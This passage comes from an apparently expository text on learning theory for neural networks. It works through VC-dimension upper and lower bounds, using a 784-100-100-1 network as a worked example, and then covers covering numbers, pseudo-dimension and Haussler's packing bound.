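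The effective depth lies between 1 and L and depends on where the parameters are. A parameter in layer j is included in W_j and every later total, so the sum W_1 + … + W_L counts it L − j + 1 times, which is L times for a first-layer parameter and once for a parameter of the output unit. The proof shows why location matters. Changing a first-layer weight alters the incoming sums of units in every later layer, and so can move the boundaries at which all of them switch, whereas changing an output weight affects only the final sign. Bartlett and colleagues remark that nobody had observed this dependence on location before. The networks that come closest to the bound also have most of their parameters near the input.

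The theorem also covers activation functions made of p + 1 polynomial pieces of degree at most r. Each unit then has p breakpoints to compare its incoming sum with, so there are p times as many polynomials, and R becomes the sum of h_i(1 + (i − 1)r^(i−1)). Replacing R by pR in the bound gives the general statement. Three cases behave differently:

- For r = 0, as with thresholds, each unit's output is constant within a region. The polynomials of a layer then involve only that layer's own parameters, L̄ is replaced by 1, and the rate is again W log U.
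- For r = 1, the degree grows by one per layer, and its logarithm disappears into the log U already present.
- For r ≥ 2, the degree can multiply by r at every layer. Its logarithm is then proportional to L, which adds a term of order L̄WL, or at most WL².

In 1998, Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir used much the same argument to prove a bound of order WL log W + WL² for all piecewise-polynomial activations. The bound for ReLU networks is tighter because it uses the fact that their polynomial degree grows slowly with depth.

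### A network of shape 784-100-100-1

The network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units again serves as an example, now with ReLU units in place of thresholds. Its layers have 78,500, 10,100 and 101 parameters, so W = 88,701. The running totals are W_1 = 78,500, W_2 = 88,600 and W_3 = 88,701. Their sum, 255,801, divided by W gives an effective depth of 2.88, which is close to the maximum of 3 because almost nine-tenths of the parameters are in the first layer. The weighted count of units is R = 100 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 1 = 303.

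With these numbers, log₂(2eR) is 10.69 and log₂(4eR × 10.69) is 15.10. Multiplying 15.10 by 255,801 and adding L = 3 gives a VC dimension of at most about 3.86 million, or 44 points per parameter. With that value of d, the two-sample bound is vacuous below roughly 170 million examples.

The simplifications at the end of the proof account for little of this. Solving the original product numerically lowers the limit only to 3.31 million. At that number of points, the first layer contributes a factor of about 2^1,137,000 to the count of labellings, the second about 2^1,357,000 and the output about 2^821,000.

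The bound is smaller when the wide layer is near the output. The shape 100-100-784-1 has slightly more parameters, 90,069, but its effective depth is only 2.10, and the theorem bounds its VC dimension by 3.38 million.

A much cruder argument, counting the possible parameter settings, gives a smaller bound than Theorem 6 in ordinary computer arithmetic. At 32 bits per parameter, it limits the VC dimension of the 784-100-100-1 network to 2.84 million. Theorem 6 gives the smaller bound only at 44 bits per parameter or more. Goldberg and Jerrum call the bit-counting bound unenlightening because it depends on how a machine stores numbers and not on any feature of the class. That objection is fair if the aim is to learn how depth or the choice of activation affects capacity, but bit counting still gives the better numerical guarantee for this network at 32 bits.

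### Boolean formulas of polynomial inequalities

A second route to an upper bound ignores the layers. Goldberg and Jerrum consider any class with W real parameters in which a Boolean formula determines the label. The formula combines s polynomial inequalities or equalities, of degree at most r in the inputs and parameters, with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the class shatters d inputs. Substituting these inputs into the formula leaves ds polynomials in the W parameters, and the signs of these polynomials determine all d labels. A version of Warren's lemma that tells zero apart from negative values allows at most (8erds/W)^W sign lists, so 2^d cannot exceed this number. Solving for d gives

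d ≤ 2W log₂(8ers).

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and no biases. It has four weights and outputs w_3·max(0, w_1x) + w_4·max(0, w_2x). The inequalities w_1x > 0 and w_2x > 0 determine which hidden units are active. If neither is active, the output and the label are both 0. If only the first is active, the label is 1 exactly when w_3w_1x > 0, and if only the second is active, when w_4w_2x > 0. If both are active, the condition is w_3w_1x + w_4w_2x > 0. The formula thus needs five inequalities of degree at most 3, so the VC dimension is at most 8 log₂(8e × 15), or 66. The true value is 2 because, without biases, multiplying x by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so all positive inputs receive the same label, as do all negative inputs.

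In a larger ReLU network, whether a unit is active depends on which earlier units are active, and the formula has to provide for every combination. Bartlett and colleagues show that fewer than 2 · 3^U inequalities suffice, each of degree at most U + 1. The logarithm of their number is proportional to U, and the bound becomes

d ≤ 2W log₂(16e(U + 1) · 3^U),

which is of order WU. Some ReLU networks attain this order. The same order holds for any piecewise-polynomial activation with a fixed number of pieces and a fixed degree, and it improves on the W² that follows from the earlier work of Goldberg and Jerrum.

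For the 784-100-100-1 network, the formula gives 58.8 million, about fifteen times the limit from Theorem 6. Its derivation counts every combination of active and inactive units, whereas the layer-by-layer argument counts only as many as Warren's lemma allows. For ReLU networks, the WU rate is smaller only when the average number of units per layer is below roughly the logarithm of U. The rate is more useful for activations of degree 2 or higher, where it is smaller than the WL² term whenever the average number of units per layer is less than the number of layers.

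Goldberg and Jerrum derive a further bound for any program that computes the label from the inputs and the W parameters in at most t steps, each an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison. Each step at most doubles the degree of the quantities involved, and t steps can branch into at most 2^t paths. Both r and s are therefore at most 2^t, so the VC dimension is at most of order Wt. They interpret this as a limit on how much information a program can extract from a real number in a given time. Evaluating a ReLU network takes a number of steps proportional to W, which gives the W² bound.

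They also construct classes that attain their general bounds up to a constant factor. A better bound for neural networks therefore has to use a property specific to networks, as the layer-by-layer argument does.

### Sigmoid networks

The program bound covers some smooth activation functions. One example, from Goldberg and Jerrum, is the S-shaped function that equals 1 − 1/(2x + 2) for positive x and 1/(2 − 2x) for negative x. The bound does not cover the standard sigmoid, because no fixed number of arithmetic steps computes its exponential exactly.

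Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1993 that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension, but their proof gave no explicit bound. *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (Karpinski and Macintyre, 1997) gave the first polynomial bound, of order W²U² for a network with W parameters and U units. Since a network has at least as many parameters as units, this is at most of order W⁴.

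Their proof starts from the observation that Warren's argument also works without polynomials, given a limit, B, on the number of separate pieces that the solutions of up to W simultaneous equations can form. The VC dimension is then at most 2 log₂ B + (16 + 2 log₂ s)W, where s is again the number of conditions in the formula for the label. To find B for a sigmoid network, Karpinski and Macintyre introduce two extra variables for each unit and each fixed input, the incoming sum Z and the output Y, which are related by Y(1 + e^(−Z)) = 1. The system involves up to W inputs at once, so it contains about WU exponentials. A theorem of Askold Khovanski limits the number of pieces for a system with q exponentials, and the largest factor in that limit is 2^(q(q−1)/2). Setting q = WU and taking the logarithm gives a term of order (WU)².

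For the 784-100-100-1 network, this leading term alone is about 3.2 × 10^14, more than eighty million times the upper bound for ReLU units. No known property of sigmoids explains so large a difference. Karpinski and Macintyre strongly suspected that Khovanski's factor could be reduced to about q^q, which would lower the bound to roughly the order of WU log(WU). Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, still list the quadratic expression as the upper bound for two-layer sigmoid networks with real-valued inputs.

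Huang and Li show that if the inputs are whole numbers of limited size, the VC dimension of such two-layer networks grows only in proportion to W, up to logarithmic factors. The restriction helps because, for a whole number x, e^(−wx) is the x-th power of e^(−w). Taking e^(−w) as the variable therefore leaves only ratios of polynomials, and Warren's lemma can again be used to count their signs.

Even the weak bound for real inputs has a consequence outside statistics. Karpinski and Macintyre conclude from it that a sigmoid architecture able to compute every Boolean function of k bits must have size exponential in k. There are 2^(2^k) such functions, and a class of VC dimension d contains at most about 2^(kd) of them. Earlier methods could not rule out that a small architecture could compute them all, given suitable real weights for each.

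The table lists the upper bounds by activation function. Its last column applies them to the 784-100-100-1 network.

| Activation | Order of the upper bound | Source | Limit for 784-100-100-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant (threshold) | W log U | Baum and Haussler | 1.61 million |
| Piecewise linear (ReLU) | WL log W; also WU | Bartlett and colleagues | 3.86 million |
| Piecewise polynomial (squared ReLU) | WL² + WL log W; also WU | Bartlett and colleagues | 3.99 million |
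| Sigmoid | W²U² | Karpinski and Macintyre | about 3.2 × 10^14 |

Squaring the ReLU hardly changes the limit at three layers, since the WL² term needs depth to make itself felt.

In *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems*, Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove VC bounds for the higher-order derivatives of squared-ReLU and tanh networks. They study networks trained to solve differential equations, where the training loss involves derivatives of the network. The bounds let them control the error without limiting the size of the weights.

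### Networks definable in an o-minimal structure

Current architectures contain operations that the table does not cover. For example, the attention layers of transformers use exponentials to weight the parts of an input. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove that nearly all of these architectures have finite sample complexity. Their proof uses the same branch of logic as Macintyre and Sontag's earlier work.

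A structure, in this sense, is a collection of subsets of the line, the plane and every higher-dimensional space, called the definable sets. It must contain every set described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The union, intersection and product of two definable sets must be definable, and so must the complement of a definable set and its projection onto fewer coordinates. The structure is o-minimal if every definable subset of the line consists of finitely many points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph is a definable set.

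Alex Wilkie proved that the exponential function belongs to an o-minimal structure. The sine function on the whole line does not belong to any, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. The same endless oscillation gave the one-parameter sine class its infinite VC dimension.

A network with a single parameter θ shows how o-minimality limits shattering. For each input x, the values of θ for which the network outputs 1 form a definable subset of the real line, which by o-minimality is a finite union of points and intervals. By a standard theorem, some number N bounds how many points and intervals are needed for any x. For m inputs, these sets have at most 2Nm endpoints in total. The labelling can change only at an endpoint, so the network produces at most 4Nm + 1 labellings. Shattering m inputs requires 2^m labellings, which exceeds this bound when m is large enough. For polynomials,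 the degree gives a value for N, but o-minimality guarantees only that some N exists.

Definable functions remain definable when one feeds into another, so it is enough to check a network's components. Kratsios and colleagues do this for linear and convolutional layers, the common activation functions, softmax attention, normalisation, pooling and mixture-of-experts layers. For binary classification with any fixed architecture built from such parts, they show that training and expected error differ by at most ε for every setting of the parameters at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

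n ≥ C(K + ln(1/δ))/ε².

C is a universal constant, and K depends on the architecture but not on the distribution or the size of the weights. A similar result holds for regression with a bounded loss.

The theorem gives no value for K, and its proof provides no practical way to compute one. Because the theorem fixes the depth, width and sequence length, it does not describe how K grows with network size. It covers recurrent networks only when they run for a fixed number of steps. It covers sine-based position encodings on a bounded range of positions, provided that any trainable frequencies are also bounded.

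Some of these models trivially have finite VC dimension. A transformer that reads sequences of T tokens from a vocabulary of V can receive only V^T different inputs, so it cannot shatter more than V^T points. A value of K far below V^T would be new for such a model. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures from one another. They expect explicit values to come from a recent refinement of o-minimality that assigns definable sets a measure of complexity, similar to the degree of a polynomial.

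## Lower bounds on the VC dimension of neural networks

An upper bound on VC dimension may be large only because its proof is loose. To rule this out, one has to find a large set of inputs and show how to choose weights that produce each possible labelling of it. Such constructions show that the upper bounds for threshold and ReLU networks grow at nearly the same rate as the VC dimension itself.

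### Threshold networks

A single threshold unit has a VC dimension equal to its number of parameters. In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, Bartlett (1993) proved that the VC dimension of any two-layer threshold network is at least proportional to its number of parameters, W. Many researchers conjectured that it is also at most proportional to W at any depth, since it is hard to imagine a network's VC dimension exceeding the sum of its units' VC dimensions.

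Maass (1994) disproved the conjecture in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* by showing that, for every depth of three layers or more, some threshold networks have a VC dimension of order W log W, even if all inputs are 0 or 1. The upper bound of Cover and of Baum and Haussler therefore has the best possible rate.

For any k that is a power of two, Maass builds a three-layer network with about 16k² connections that shatters k² log₂ k points. Half of the weights depend on the labelling. Each of these is a whole number from 1 to k, so it can store log₂ k bits. The log₂ k factor makes the points outnumber the connections only once k reaches 131,072, when the network has about 275 billion connections.

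### Bit extraction

ReLU units output real numbers, so one weight can store many labels as its binary digits, and later layers can read them off, a technique known as bit extraction. Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, used an early version to shatter n² points with 19n − 13 weights in a network of threshold and linear units (for n = 100, 10,000 points with 1,887 weights). Steep sigmoids can approximate the threshold units, and sigmoids with small weights can approximate the linear ones, so sigmoid networks can also have a VC dimension of order W². This settled an open question by showing that the W log W bound for threshold networks does not extend to continuous activations. The upper bound for sigmoids, W²U², remains far higher.

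Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov obtained a lower bound of order WL in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* by extracting one digit at a time. Theorem 9 of Bartlett and colleagues improves this bound by extracting r digits at a time.

Their network has two groups of inputs, n in the first and m in the second. (Here n is a size in the construction, not the number of training examples.) At each point to be shattered, exactly one input in each group is 1 and the rest are 0. We write (j, i) for the point where these are input j of the first group and input i of the second. There are mn such points, and their desired labels form a table with n columns and m rows, with the label of (j, i) in column j and row i.

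**Storing the labels.** Column j is a string of m zeros and ones. Writing it after a binary point gives a number a_j between 0 and 1 whose i-th digit is the label of (j, i). For example, the column 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.1011 in binary, or 11/16. The numbers a_1, …, a_n are the weights from the first group of inputs to a single unit in the first layer. No other parameter depends on the labels.

**Selecting a column.** Only input j of the first group is 1, so the first-layer unit outputs a_j.

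A block of five layers takes a number b and returns its first r binary digits and the remainder. When r = 1, the block returns the digit 1 if b is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and the remainder is 2b minus that digit. Starting from 11/16 and applying the block again to each remainder gives the digits 1, 0, 1 and 1, with remainders 6/16, 12/16, 8/16 and 0.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at 1/2. Instead, the function can climb from 0 to 1 in the gap just below 1/2, because b is always a multiple of 2^(−m) and is never inside that gap. For larger r, the block divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal intervals and uses five units per interval to detect whether b lies in it. The interval that contains b determines all r digits at once.

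**Returning one digit.** After m/r blocks, all the digits b_1, …, b_m of a_j are available. Let z_t be input t of the second group. For each t from 1 to m, a unit computes max(0, z_t + b_t − 1), which is 1 if z_t and b_t are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Since z_t is 1 only for t = i, the outputs of these units sum to b_i, the label of (j, i).

### Theorem 9 and the remaining gap

If r divides m, the network has 3 + 5m/r layers and

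2 + n + 4m + (m/r)((11 + r)2^r + 2r + 2)

parameters. With r = 1, m = 10 and n = 1,000, this comes to 53 layers and 1,322 parameters, which shatter at least 10,000 points. Of the parameters, 1,000 store labels and the other 322 stay the same for all 2^10,000 labellings. A single threshold unit with 1,322 parameters can shatter only 1,322 points.

Larger blocks reduce the depth but need more parameters. With r = 5, a network of 13 layers and 2,090 parameters shatters the same 10,000 points. To get the best rate for a given W and L, Bartlett and colleagues set r to half of log₂(W/L) and m to rL/8. If W is much larger than L, the blocks then use only a small part of the parameters, which leaves n close to W. The number of shattered points, mn, is therefore of order

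WL log(W/L).

The upper bound is of order WL log W. If L is at most W^0.99, the logarithms in the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant factor, so the rates agree. They also agree when L is proportional to W, because the W² upper bound of Goldberg and Jerrum then matches the lower bound. The rate is uncertain only for depths between these two cases, and only by a logarithmic factor. Sakurai (1998), in *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, had already stated a similar lower bound, of order WL log(U/L), for a fixed activation function.

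With r = 1, the construction also attains the WU rate, since W is then of order m + n and U is of order m. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with a fixed, sufficiently large width lies between two constant multiples of L². In such networks W is proportional to L, so this is again the W² rate.

These results describe rates, and the constants still leave a wide range of possible VC dimensions. For the 53-layer network, Theorem 6 gives an upper bound of about 1.17 million. The bound from Boolean formulas lowers this to about 586,000, which is still nearly sixty times the number of points in the construction.

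The lower bound also holds only for the architecture that Bartlett and colleagues build. Theorem 9 needs at least eight layers, as they note, so it gives no lower bound for the three-layer 784-100-100-1 network. The points are also special. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) shows that bit extraction does not carry over to irregularly spaced points. If the distance between N points may be exponentially small in N, a ReLU network needs on the order of N parameters to fit arbitrary values at them.

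### Why x mod 2 limits bit extraction

A better construction would have to extract more digits from each weight, but the network's depth and size limit how many it can extract. Multiplying a_j by 2^m gives a whole number x between 0 and 2^m − 1. The last digit of a_j is 0 when x is even and 1 when x is odd, so the output of a network that returns this digit must switch 2^m − 1 times as x increases over this range.

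With x as its only input, a ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces. Each piece can cross the height 1/2 only once, so the function needs at least 2^m − 1 pieces. Bartlett and colleagues bound the number of pieces by counting the paths from the input to the output. Each layer multiplies the number of paths by at most about the number of connections into it, and the product is largest when every layer has the same number. The function therefore has at most (24W/L)^L pieces, from which it follows that

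m ≤ L log₂(26W/L).

The number of stored columns, n, is at most W, so mn is at most of order WL log(W/L), which Theorem 9 already attains. For instance, in a network with 53 layers and 1,322 parameters, bit extraction could read at most 495 digits from each weight. Unlike the upper bounds on VC dimension, this argument does not use Warren's lemma. It limits only bit extraction, so another construction could still close the logarithmic gap.

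For activations of degree 2 or higher, a larger gap remains between the lower bound of order WL log(W/L) and the upper bound of order WL² + WL log W. Bartlett and colleagues write that closing it will require a different technique, but their theorem does not establish this, because for these activations it allows m to grow like L², which would be enough for a lower bound of order WL².

### A sine function with one parameter

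Bit extraction shows that the VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters by a large factor. The sine class, sgn(sin(ax)), has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter.

The proof in Czech Technical University's *Statistical Machine Learning (WS2025/26) Seminar* (2025) uses the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, where the i-th point is x_i = 10^(−i). Given any labels for the first m points, let c_i be 1 if the i-th label is 0, and 0 if the label is 1. Then set

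a = π(1 + c_1·10 + c_2·10² + … + c_m·10^m).

For the labels 1, 0, 1 this gives a = 101π. The values of ax at the three points are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive, as required.

Multiplying a by x_i shifts its decimal digits i places to the right. The digits c_j with j > i then contribute even multiples of π, which do not affect the sine. The digit c_i contributes either 0 or π, and adding π reverses the sign. The remaining terms add up to a positive amount smaller than π, so they cannot change the sign. The sign of sin(ax_i) therefore depends only on c_i. As in bit extraction, the digits of one number store the labels and the input selects a digit, but here the periodicity of the sine replaces the layers that extract the digit.

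The inputs must be allowed to become arbitrarily small or large. Huang and Li prove that for two-layer sine networks whose inputs are whole numbers of limited size, the Natarajan dimension, a version of VC dimension for more than two classes, is at most proportional to W, up to logarithmic factors.

Both constructions also depend on very precise weights. To label 1,000 points, the sine class needs a value of a/π with about 1,000 decimal digits. The 53-layer network needs ten binary digits in each of its 1,000 stored weights. If a computer kept only the first eight digits and set the other two to zero, the network would output 0 on the last two rows of the table, which contain 2,000 of the 10,000 points. The units that detect intervals also need a steep slope of 2^(m+2), which is 4,096 for m = 10.

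At a fixed precision, the VC dimension of a network with W weights cannot keep growing with depth. With 32-bit weights, the network can compute at most 2^(32W) different functions, so its VC dimension is at most 32W, however many layers it has. The W log W lower bound for threshold networks requires less precision, because Maass's weights need only on the order of log W bits each.

In all these constructions the weights are chosen by hand, and the proofs do not imply that training would find them. Experiments that train networks on random labels address that question.

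### What a large VC dimension implies for learning

The VC dimension, d, also limits what any learner can achieve from a small sample. Suppose the number of training examples, n, is at most d/2. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves that for every learner there is a distribution on which its expected error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although some function in the class makes no errors.

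To prove this, choose 2n points that the class shatters, draw inputs uniformly from them, and label each point with a fair coin flip. Because the class shatters the points, it contains a function that matches all the labels. The learner sees at most n of the points. On the unseen points, its predictions are right half the time on average. These points make up at least half of the distribution, so the error, averaged over labellings and samples, is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give an average error of at least 1/4 over samples.

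The constants follow because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the error were above 1/8 with probability less than 1/7, its average would be less than 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8) = 1/4.

The 53-layer network has a VC dimension of at least 10,000, so the theorem applies to any sample of up to 5,000 examples. For larger samples, Sutherland proves that some distribution forces an error above (d − 1)/(32n) with probability greater than 1/100, a counterpart to the lower bound on sample size by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. This distribution puts most of its probability on a single point and spreads the rest over the other shattered points, so a sample often misses at least half of them. With d = 10,000 and n = 100,000, the forced error is about 0.3%. If the labels need not come from a function in the class, some distribution forces an error at least √(d/(320n)) above that of the best function, with probability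 at least 1/64. For the same d and n, this is about 1.8 percentage points.

A guarantee that covers every distribution can therefore require far more examples than a deep ReLU network has parameters. But the theorem concerns only the worst distribution, which depends on the learner and the sample size, and whose labels come from coin flips on specially chosen points. Sutherland calls such lower bounds "extremely 'worst-case'" and points out that the world is not uniformly random, so some learners work better than others in practice. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, has infinite VC dimension (MLweb, *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*), but it predicts well on many real problems where nearby inputs tend to share a label.

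## Covering numbers and dimensions for real-valued functions

The growth function counts labellings, so it applies only to functions with two values. A network with a real output can produce infinitely many outputs even on a single input, because changing the output bias alone can move the output to any real number. Reducing each output to its sign makes the count finite but discards its size, which the squared error and similar losses depend on. For example, a function with values between 0.1 and 1 is positive on every input, so it labels every input 1, and the class of all such functions has VC dimension 0. Yet this class can fit any targets between 0.1 and 1 exactly on any sample of distinct inputs.

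Covering numbers restore a finite count by treating functions as interchangeable if their outputs nearly agree on the sample.

### Distances on a sample

The empirical L_q distance between two functions f and g on the sample x_1, …, x_n is

‖f − g‖_q = ( (1/n) Σ |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|^q )^(1/q).

For q = ∞, the distance between f and g is the largest of the differences |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|. If f and g differ by 1 at one of 100 sample points and agree at the rest, their L_1 distance is 0.01, their L_2 distance is 0.1 and their L_∞ distance is 1.

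The distance never falls as q grows. To see this, let p be larger than q. Raising a non-negative number to the power p/q is a convex operation, so by Jensen's inequality the power of an average is at most the average of the powers:

( (1/n) Σ |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|^q )^(p/q) ≤ (1/n) Σ |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|^p.

Taking the p-th root of both sides gives ‖f − g‖_q ≤ ‖f − g‖_p. The L_∞ distance is at least as large as all of these, since an average never exceeds its largest term.

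Even for a simple class, measuring distance only on the sample can make an infinite covering number finite. The indicator functions of two rays with different cut-offs differ by 1 between the cut-offs, so no finite set of functions can approximate every ray to within less than 1/2 on the whole line. On n sample points, however, the rays produce only n + 1 different lists of values.

### Covering and packing numbers

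An ε-cover of H on a sample is a set of functions, called centres, such that every member of H lies within ε of at least one centre. The covering number N_q(ε, x_1, …, x_n) is the size of the smallest ε-cover in the L_q distance. *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* (Kakade) defines the uniform covering number N_q(ε, n) as the largest covering number over all samples of size n. Its logarithm is the metric entropy. When q is less than p, the L_q distance is no larger than the L_p distance, so an ε-cover in L_p is also an ε-cover in L_q. Covering numbers therefore never decrease as q increases.

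Kakade lets the centres be any lists of n real numbers, which makes the cover external. In an internal cover, every centre belongs to H. An internal ε-cover may need more centres than an external ε-cover, but it never needs more than an external ε/2-cover does. Replacing each centre of an external ε/2-cover with a member of H within ε/2 of it, and dropping any centre that has no such member, gives an internal ε-cover by the triangle inequality. The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. If H contains only the constant functions 0 and 1, the constant 1/2 covers both with ε = 1/2, but a single centre from H needs ε = 1.

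Packing numbers approach the size of H from the other side. The packing number M_q(ε) is the largest number of functions in H that are pairwise more than ε apart on the sample. It is often easier to bound, and it agrees with the covering number up to a factor of 2 in ε:

M_q(2ε) ≤ N_q(ε) ≤ M_q(ε).

For the right-hand inequality, take a packing of maximum size. Every function in H must lie within ε of a member of this packing, since otherwise we could add it to get a larger packing. The packing is therefore an internal ε-cover. For the left-hand inequality, take functions that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. No centre can lie within ε of two of them, so any ε-cover needs a separate centre for each.

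For 0/1-valued functions and ε below 1, the largest internal L_∞ covering number over samples of size n equals the growth function Π(n). Two different labellings of a sample differ by 1 at some point, so their L_∞ distance is 1 and each centre covers only its own labelling. The smallest internal cover therefore has one centre for each labelling that H produces on the sample. External covers give the same count for ε below 1/2, but for larger ε they can be smaller, because the constant 1/2 lies within 1/2 of every labelling.

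Smaller values of q allow much smaller covers. On 1,000 points, the 1,001 labellings by rays differ only in their number of ones. In the L_1 distance with ε = 0.05, each labelling covers every labelling whose number of ones is within 50 of its own, so ten labellings can cover the whole class. Ten are still enough for a million points, although the growth function is then 1,000,001.

### Pseudo-dimension

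Bounding the covering numbers of a class H of real-valued functions requires a counterpart of the VC dimension. One such counterpart is David Pollard's pseudo-dimension, which uses a separate threshold for each point. It is the largest m for which there are points x_1, …, x_m and thresholds r_1, …, r_m such that, for each of the 2^m ways to label the points 0 or 1, some f in H satisfies f(x_i) > r_i exactly at the points labelled 1. For 0/1-valued functions, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension.

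The lines ax + b have pseudo-dimension 2. A line can take any two values at two points, so it can lie above or below two thresholds in all four combinations. Three points never allow all eight combinations, because a line's value at the middle point is a weighted average of its values at the outer two. If the middle threshold is at least the same weighted average of the outer thresholds, no line exceeds only the middle threshold. If the middle threshold is below that average, every line that exceeds the outer two thresholds also exceeds the middle one. In general, linear functions of k inputs with a bias have pseudo-dimension k + 1.

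Bartlett and colleagues state that the pseudo-dimension of a network of fixed architecture equals its VC dimension, but exact equality fails for some architectures. The pseudo-dimension is always at least as large as the VC dimension, because setting every threshold to zero turns the definition of pseudo-dimension into that of VC dimension. The idea behind the reverse inequality is that the output bias can absorb a threshold, but a network has only one output bias, while the thresholds may differ from point to point.

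A counterexample is the network a·max(0, wx + b) + c, with one input and one hidden unit. Its output is monotone in x, so its VC dimension is 2. But its pseudo-dimension is at least 3, because its output can exceed the thresholds 0, 1 and 2 at the points 0, 1 and 2, respectively, in all eight combinations. For example, 2 − max(0, 2 − 2x) takes the values 0, 2 and 2, exceeding only the middle threshold, and 0.5 + max(0, 2.5x − 2.5) takes the values 0.5, 0.5 and 3, exceeding only the first and last.

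In general, the pseudo-dimension of H equals the VC dimension of the class of 0/1-valued functions that take a pair (x, y) and return 1 if f(x) > y, for f in H. A network that computes f can be made to compute such a function by adding an input y and connecting it to the output unit with weight −1. So the pseudo-dimension is at most the VC dimension of a network with one extra input and one extra connection.

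The layer-by-layer upper bound also holds for the pseudo-dimension, because subtracting a threshold r_j from the j-th output changes neither the degree nor the number of variables of the polynomials in the proof. The bound of 3.86 million for the 784-100-100-1 network therefore applies to its pseudo-dimension too.

### Haussler's bound

David Haussler proved that a class of 0/1-valued functions with VC dimension d has L_1 packing numbers of at most

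M_1(ε) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d

on samples of any size. An earlier bound by Richard Dudley had an additional factor of log(1/ε) inside the power, according to Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*. Haussler also constructed classes that attain the same form with a smaller constant in place of 2e.

The proof considers the problem of predicting a label of a function chosen at random from a packing of N functions, any two of which disagree on more than a fraction ε of the sample. The predictor sees the function's labels at m − 1 random sample points and must predict its label at one more. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the revealed points have at most (em/d)^d possible labellings. If N is much larger than this, many functions in the packing usually fit the revealed labels. Any two of these disagree on more than a fraction ε of the sample, so the next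 label is still uncertain. Its variance given the revealed labels, averaged over the random choices of function and points, is at least (ε/2)(1 − (em/d)^d/N).

In a class of VC dimension d, however, m − 1 labels make the next one highly predictable, and an earlier lemma bounds the same average variance by d/m. Combining the two bounds gives

N ≤ (em/d)^d / (1 − 2d/(εm)),

and choosing m = 2(d + 1)/ε turns the right-hand side into Haussler's expression, since (1 + 1/d)^d is at most e.

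Haussler's bound extends to functions with outputs between 0 and 1. Each such function f defines a 0/1-valued function of x and y that returns 1 if f(x) > y and 0 otherwise. If y is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the 0/1-valued functions for f and g disagree at x with probability |f(x) − g(x)|. The L_1 distance between f and g is therefore the fraction of pairs (x, y) on which their 0/1-valued functions disagree, so the bound applies with the pseudo-dimension as d.

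The same functions give a bound for the L_∞ distance. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal length, at most ε, using fewer than 1/ε interior heights. With n sample points, this makes fewer than n/ε pairs (x_i, y). If f and g lie above the same heights at every sample point, their outputs fall in the same intervals and differ by at most ε. It is therefore enough to keep one member of H for each labelling of the pairs. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, for ε below 1 and n ≥ d,

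N_∞(ε, n) ≤ (en/(εd))^d.

This bound grows with n, as any L_∞ bound must. Rudelson and Vershynin give an example in *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies*. Their class has one function for each of infinitely many disjoint intervals of the line, equal to 1 on that interval and 0 elsewhere. The class has VC dimension 1, but on a sample with one point in each of n intervals it produces n + 1 labellings at L_∞ distance 1 from one another. In the L_1 distance, the zero function alone covers all of them when ε is at least 1/n.

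### What each choice of q costs

Between these extremes the cost rises steadily with q. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, then |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|^q is at most |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|, so functions within ε^q in the L_1 distance are within ε in the L_q distance. Replacing ε by ε^q in Haussler's bound gives

N_q(ε, n) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/ε^q)^d.

Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers*, quote a bound of this form for 0/1-valued classes, in which the exponent on 1/ε is also proportional to q.

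The table applies the bounds to linear functions of ten inputs, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Their pseudo-dimension is 11, and ε is 0.05.

| Distance | Upper bound on the covering number | Metric entropy, n = 1,000 | Metric entropy, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d | 55 | 55 |
| L_2 | e(d + 1)(2e/ε²)^d | 88 | 88 |
| L_∞ | (en/(εd))^d | 94 | 170 |

An L_1 cover needs the fewest centres but controls only the average error, so a centre may be far from f at a few sample points. Margin arguments use an L_∞ cover because it approximates f at every sample point, but this adds a d ln n term to the bound. Chaining, which combines covers at many values of ε, usually uses the L_2 distance.

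For large networks, the pseudo-dimension has the largest effect on these bounds. The pseudo-dimension of the 784-100-100-1 network is at most 3.86 million, so if its outputs are clipped to the same range, its L_1 metric entropy at ε = 0.05 is at most about 18 million.

### Fat-shattering dimension

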